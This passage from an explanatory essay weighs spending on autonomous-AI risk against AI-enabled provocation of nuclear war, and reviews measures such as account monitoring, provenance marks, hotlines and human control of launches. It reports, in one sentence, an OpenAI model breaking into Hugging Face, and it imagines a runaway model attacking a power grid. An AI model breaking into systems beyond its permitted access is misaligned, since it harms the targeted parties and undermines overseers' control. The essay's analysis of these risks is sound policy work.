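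risk removed per extra dollar = size of the risk × share of it that 1% more effort removes × percentage that one dollar adds to the effort

The last term accounts for neglect, because an extra dollar increases a small budget by a larger proportion. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 total. By the bulletin's own account, many of its figures are guesses and some money is counted twice. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* also offers guesses, putting spending on reducing nuclear risk at about $1 billion a year, with only about $30 million of that from private donors.

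Suppose a donor has $10 million to give. The table uses a 10% risk from autonomous AI and the pessimistic 0.2% for provocation, and assumes that 1% more effort removes 0.1% of either risk.

| Problem | Yearly spending counted | Increase from $10 million | Risk removed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI | $1.85 billion | 0.54% | 0.0054 |
| Provocation, counting only private nuclear funding | $30 million | 33% | 0.0067 |
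| Provocation, counting all nuclear spending | $1 billion | 1% | 0.0002 |

The two problems come out about equal, or autonomous AI comes out 27 times higher, depending on which budget is used. The right budget for provocation may be smaller than both, since most nuclear work has nothing to do with forgeries. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* explains that a well-funded problem can have solutions that get hardly any money. But the 0.2% estimate may be far too high. 80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from all nuclear war at about 0.01% over a century. If provocation makes up a tenth of that, the second row falls to about 0.00003. The table also leaves out the benefit of preventing other wars, which a hotline that stops a provoked war can also do.

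Private money for nuclear work is scarce. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports nearly 500 applications for 12 grants, worth $5.44 million in all. None of the 12 grant titles mentions forgery or disinformation. Many applicants wanted the money, but we can't tell from the number of applications how many had good projects.

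### The quarrel over priorities

In September 2026, Biddle argued in The Intercept that the technology industry, politicians and the press were asking whether rogue AI would end humanity, but that few people were asking the Pentagon that question. The alarm had led to calls for an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed halting AI development. Biddle wrote that nobody had clearly explained how a language model would kill everyone, whereas the false report about the Chinese ship showed a definite way for AI to start a war between nuclear powers.

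Others made similar complaints. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, say that policymakers worry about hypothetical superintelligence and overlook unreliable AI in high-stakes work. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the industry has set the terms of the debate. Singer, writing for AI Frontiers, thinks even the funding for research on AI and nuclear war goes to the wrong scenario, in which AI launches the weapons.

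Biddle has a point about the remedies. A kill switch would not have protected the Chinese ship, because the chatbot was doing what the analyst had asked, and a halt to development would have left the chatbot in use. But Biddle goes too far in writing that the episode could have led to human extinction, which even a full-scale nuclear war probably would not cause.

People who prioritize autonomous AI reply that it is the larger danger and that nuclear risk already has treaties, inspectors, military staffs and most of that $1 billion a year. Estimates of the two risks support the first point. The second is weaker in this case, because those institutions developed to deal with warheads and missiles. An analyst's chatbot falls outside both nuclear command and the regulation of advanced AI, so experts in each field can easily assume that someone else is responsible for it.

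### Does one worry crowd out the other?

The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

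In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this difference.

The experiments measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines, but Biddle's complaint is about legislators, editors and funders, who have limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but says the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation remain an open question.

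In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at institutions and found little support for the claim that concern about existential risk distracts from current harms. For example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, but readers can check the examples. A larger problem is that attention to current harms might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs between addressing current harms and addressing existential risk.

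There is also no clear sign that concern about AI has drawn funding away from nuclear risk. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about half of private nuclear funding, decided to leave the field before ChatGPT came out, so the recent alarm about AI can't explain its decision. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, runs funds for both AI and nuclear weapons. Still, a donor who gives to one has less left for the other, and nobody has tracked whether experts or congressional staff have moved between the subjects.

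*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The worries can also overlap. In one of the 2026 laboratory incidents, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* uses the case to imagine an attack on the American power grid that officials blame on China. Measures that help identify the culprit would reduce the danger whether the attack came from someone trying to provoke a war or from a runaway model.

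### What the main measures would change

The table shows which factor of the four-step estimate each measure would lower: attempts (A), success (S) or escalation to nuclear war (E). None of the measures would lower X, the chance that a nuclear war is an existential catastrophe. Lowering X would take smaller arsenals or better plans for feeding the survivors.

| Measure | Factor lowered | Helps against accidents? | Helps against autonomous AI? |
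|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies monitor users and ban accounts | A, sometimes E | A little | Yes, while the company runs the model |
| Marks of origin on media | S, sometimes E | Hardly | Hardly |
| Crisis hotlines | S and E | Yes | Yes, if a rival gets the blame for an AI's attack |
| Rules for checking AI-assisted intelligence | S | Yes | Somewhat |
| Commitments to human control of nuclear use | E, but hardly for deception | Yes, if software fails | Yes |
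| More time for launch decisions | E | Yes | Yes |

#### Monitoring by AI companies

OpenAI was still banning accounts and exposing operations in October 2026, but bans probably stop careless amateurs more often than intelligence services. The campaign against Japan's Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

This monitoring doesn't cover openly downloadable models. Suppose half of would-be provokers use a company's service and the company stops half of those. Attempts would fall by 25%, but only by about 8% if two-thirds of the people it stopped switched to open models. Monitoring is more useful for working out afterwards who did what, as the Hugging Face case showed. A company that quickly tells a government that its own model was used could prevent retaliation against the wrong country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence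 and Global Risks* (2026) suggests formal channels for AI companies to report such incidents to the US government, but so far this is only a proposal.

#### Marks of origin

Some cameras and AI generators can attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits, and some generators hide a watermark in the image or sound. The main open standard for signed records is C2PA. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make generators to mark their output in a way software can detect. A forger can avoid these measures by using an open model without the marking step or by stripping the record from the file.

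A missing record of origin is stronger evidence of forgery when more genuine files have one. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a video is forged, then finds that it has no such record. If only 10% of genuine videos have one, the officer's estimate should rise to just 53%. If 95% do, it should rise to 95%. Many genuine videos still lack these records, and much of the footage from a war zone comes from old phones and reposted clips, so the 10% case is closer to what an officer would face now.

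Marks may be more useful to someone telling the truth. A government that wants to prove its missile store is shut could film the doors with a camera that attaches a signed record of the time and place, which would make the footage harder to dismiss as fake. The rival would still have to trust the camera and believe that the missiles had no other way out.

#### Hotlines

Calls between governments helped to calm the crises of 2008 and 2019, so the evidence for them is better than for most of these measures. Calls work against forgeries, chatbot errors and ordinary misunderstandings, but only if someone answers, as Condoleezza Rice found in 2008. Someone could also use a cloned voice to deceive the other government, so a telephone line needs codes or written messages. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has always carried text.

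Washington and Beijing had no equivalent line when Dumbacher wrote in late 2025. Carnegie Corporation of New York announced 12 grants, one of which gives the mediation group Inter Mediate $440,000 to work on crisis channels between nuclear rivals. That is very little money for what respondents to the 2024 nuclear forecasting survey apparently considered the most promising reform.

#### Checking AI-assisted intelligence

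A check of the underlying intelligence stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship only just in time. A rule could require analysts to label anything a chatbot wrote, attach the original sources and have a second person read those sources before anyone plans to use force. This would catch most invented claims and some planted ones, but it would cause delays.

The United States has no such common rule, according to experts cited by Hindustan Times, and the armed forces are finding new uses for the tools. Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify missile threats. An error in identifying a missile threat would matter far more than an error about a ship's cargo.

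The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government build its own capacity to test advanced AI and plan for misuse, loss of control and AI-driven escalation together. The proposals follow a September 2025 meeting that the Federation held with the Future of Life Institute, a group known for warning about loss of control. The Institute's involvement is some evidence that concern about loss of control does not distract from other risks, though this was a single meeting of about 80 people.

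#### Human control

In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never decide to launch nuclear weapons. The agreement grew out of five years of unofficial talks, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast says that President Trump is not known to have withdrawn from it. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 calls for the same principle. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, suggests extending the agreement to all nuclear states or, if that proves too hard, having each leader make a separate declaration.

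These promises deal directly with one danger from autonomous AI, a machine with the power to launch. Governments give up little by making them because few leaders want to hand over the decision anyway, and outsiders can't easily check whether they are kept. The promises do almost nothing about provocation, since a forgery is meant to deceive the human whose control they protect.

#### Time to decide

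Giving leaders more time to decide helps against every route to nuclear war that depends on a hasty decision. Kempkey and colleagues identify five variables that deserve priority because they affect several risks at once. Two of these are the quality of information and the shrinking time for decisions. Messmer thinks AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time by analysing data faster, but could also cause a false alarm that nobody has time to question. Singer would start with limits on hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and shorten warning time.

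Most nuclear states are not moving in this direction. The United States and Russia are still ready to launch on warning, and China and India are moving towards faster launches.

Storing warheads apart from missiles would make it impossible to respond to a ten-minute hoax. But in a long crisis each side might rush to put them back, and a forger could trigger that rush too. A president could avoid this problem by deciding in advance to retaliate only after a confirmed nuclear explosion. That would need no treaty or new equipment, but it would suit only countries whose weapons could survive a first strike.
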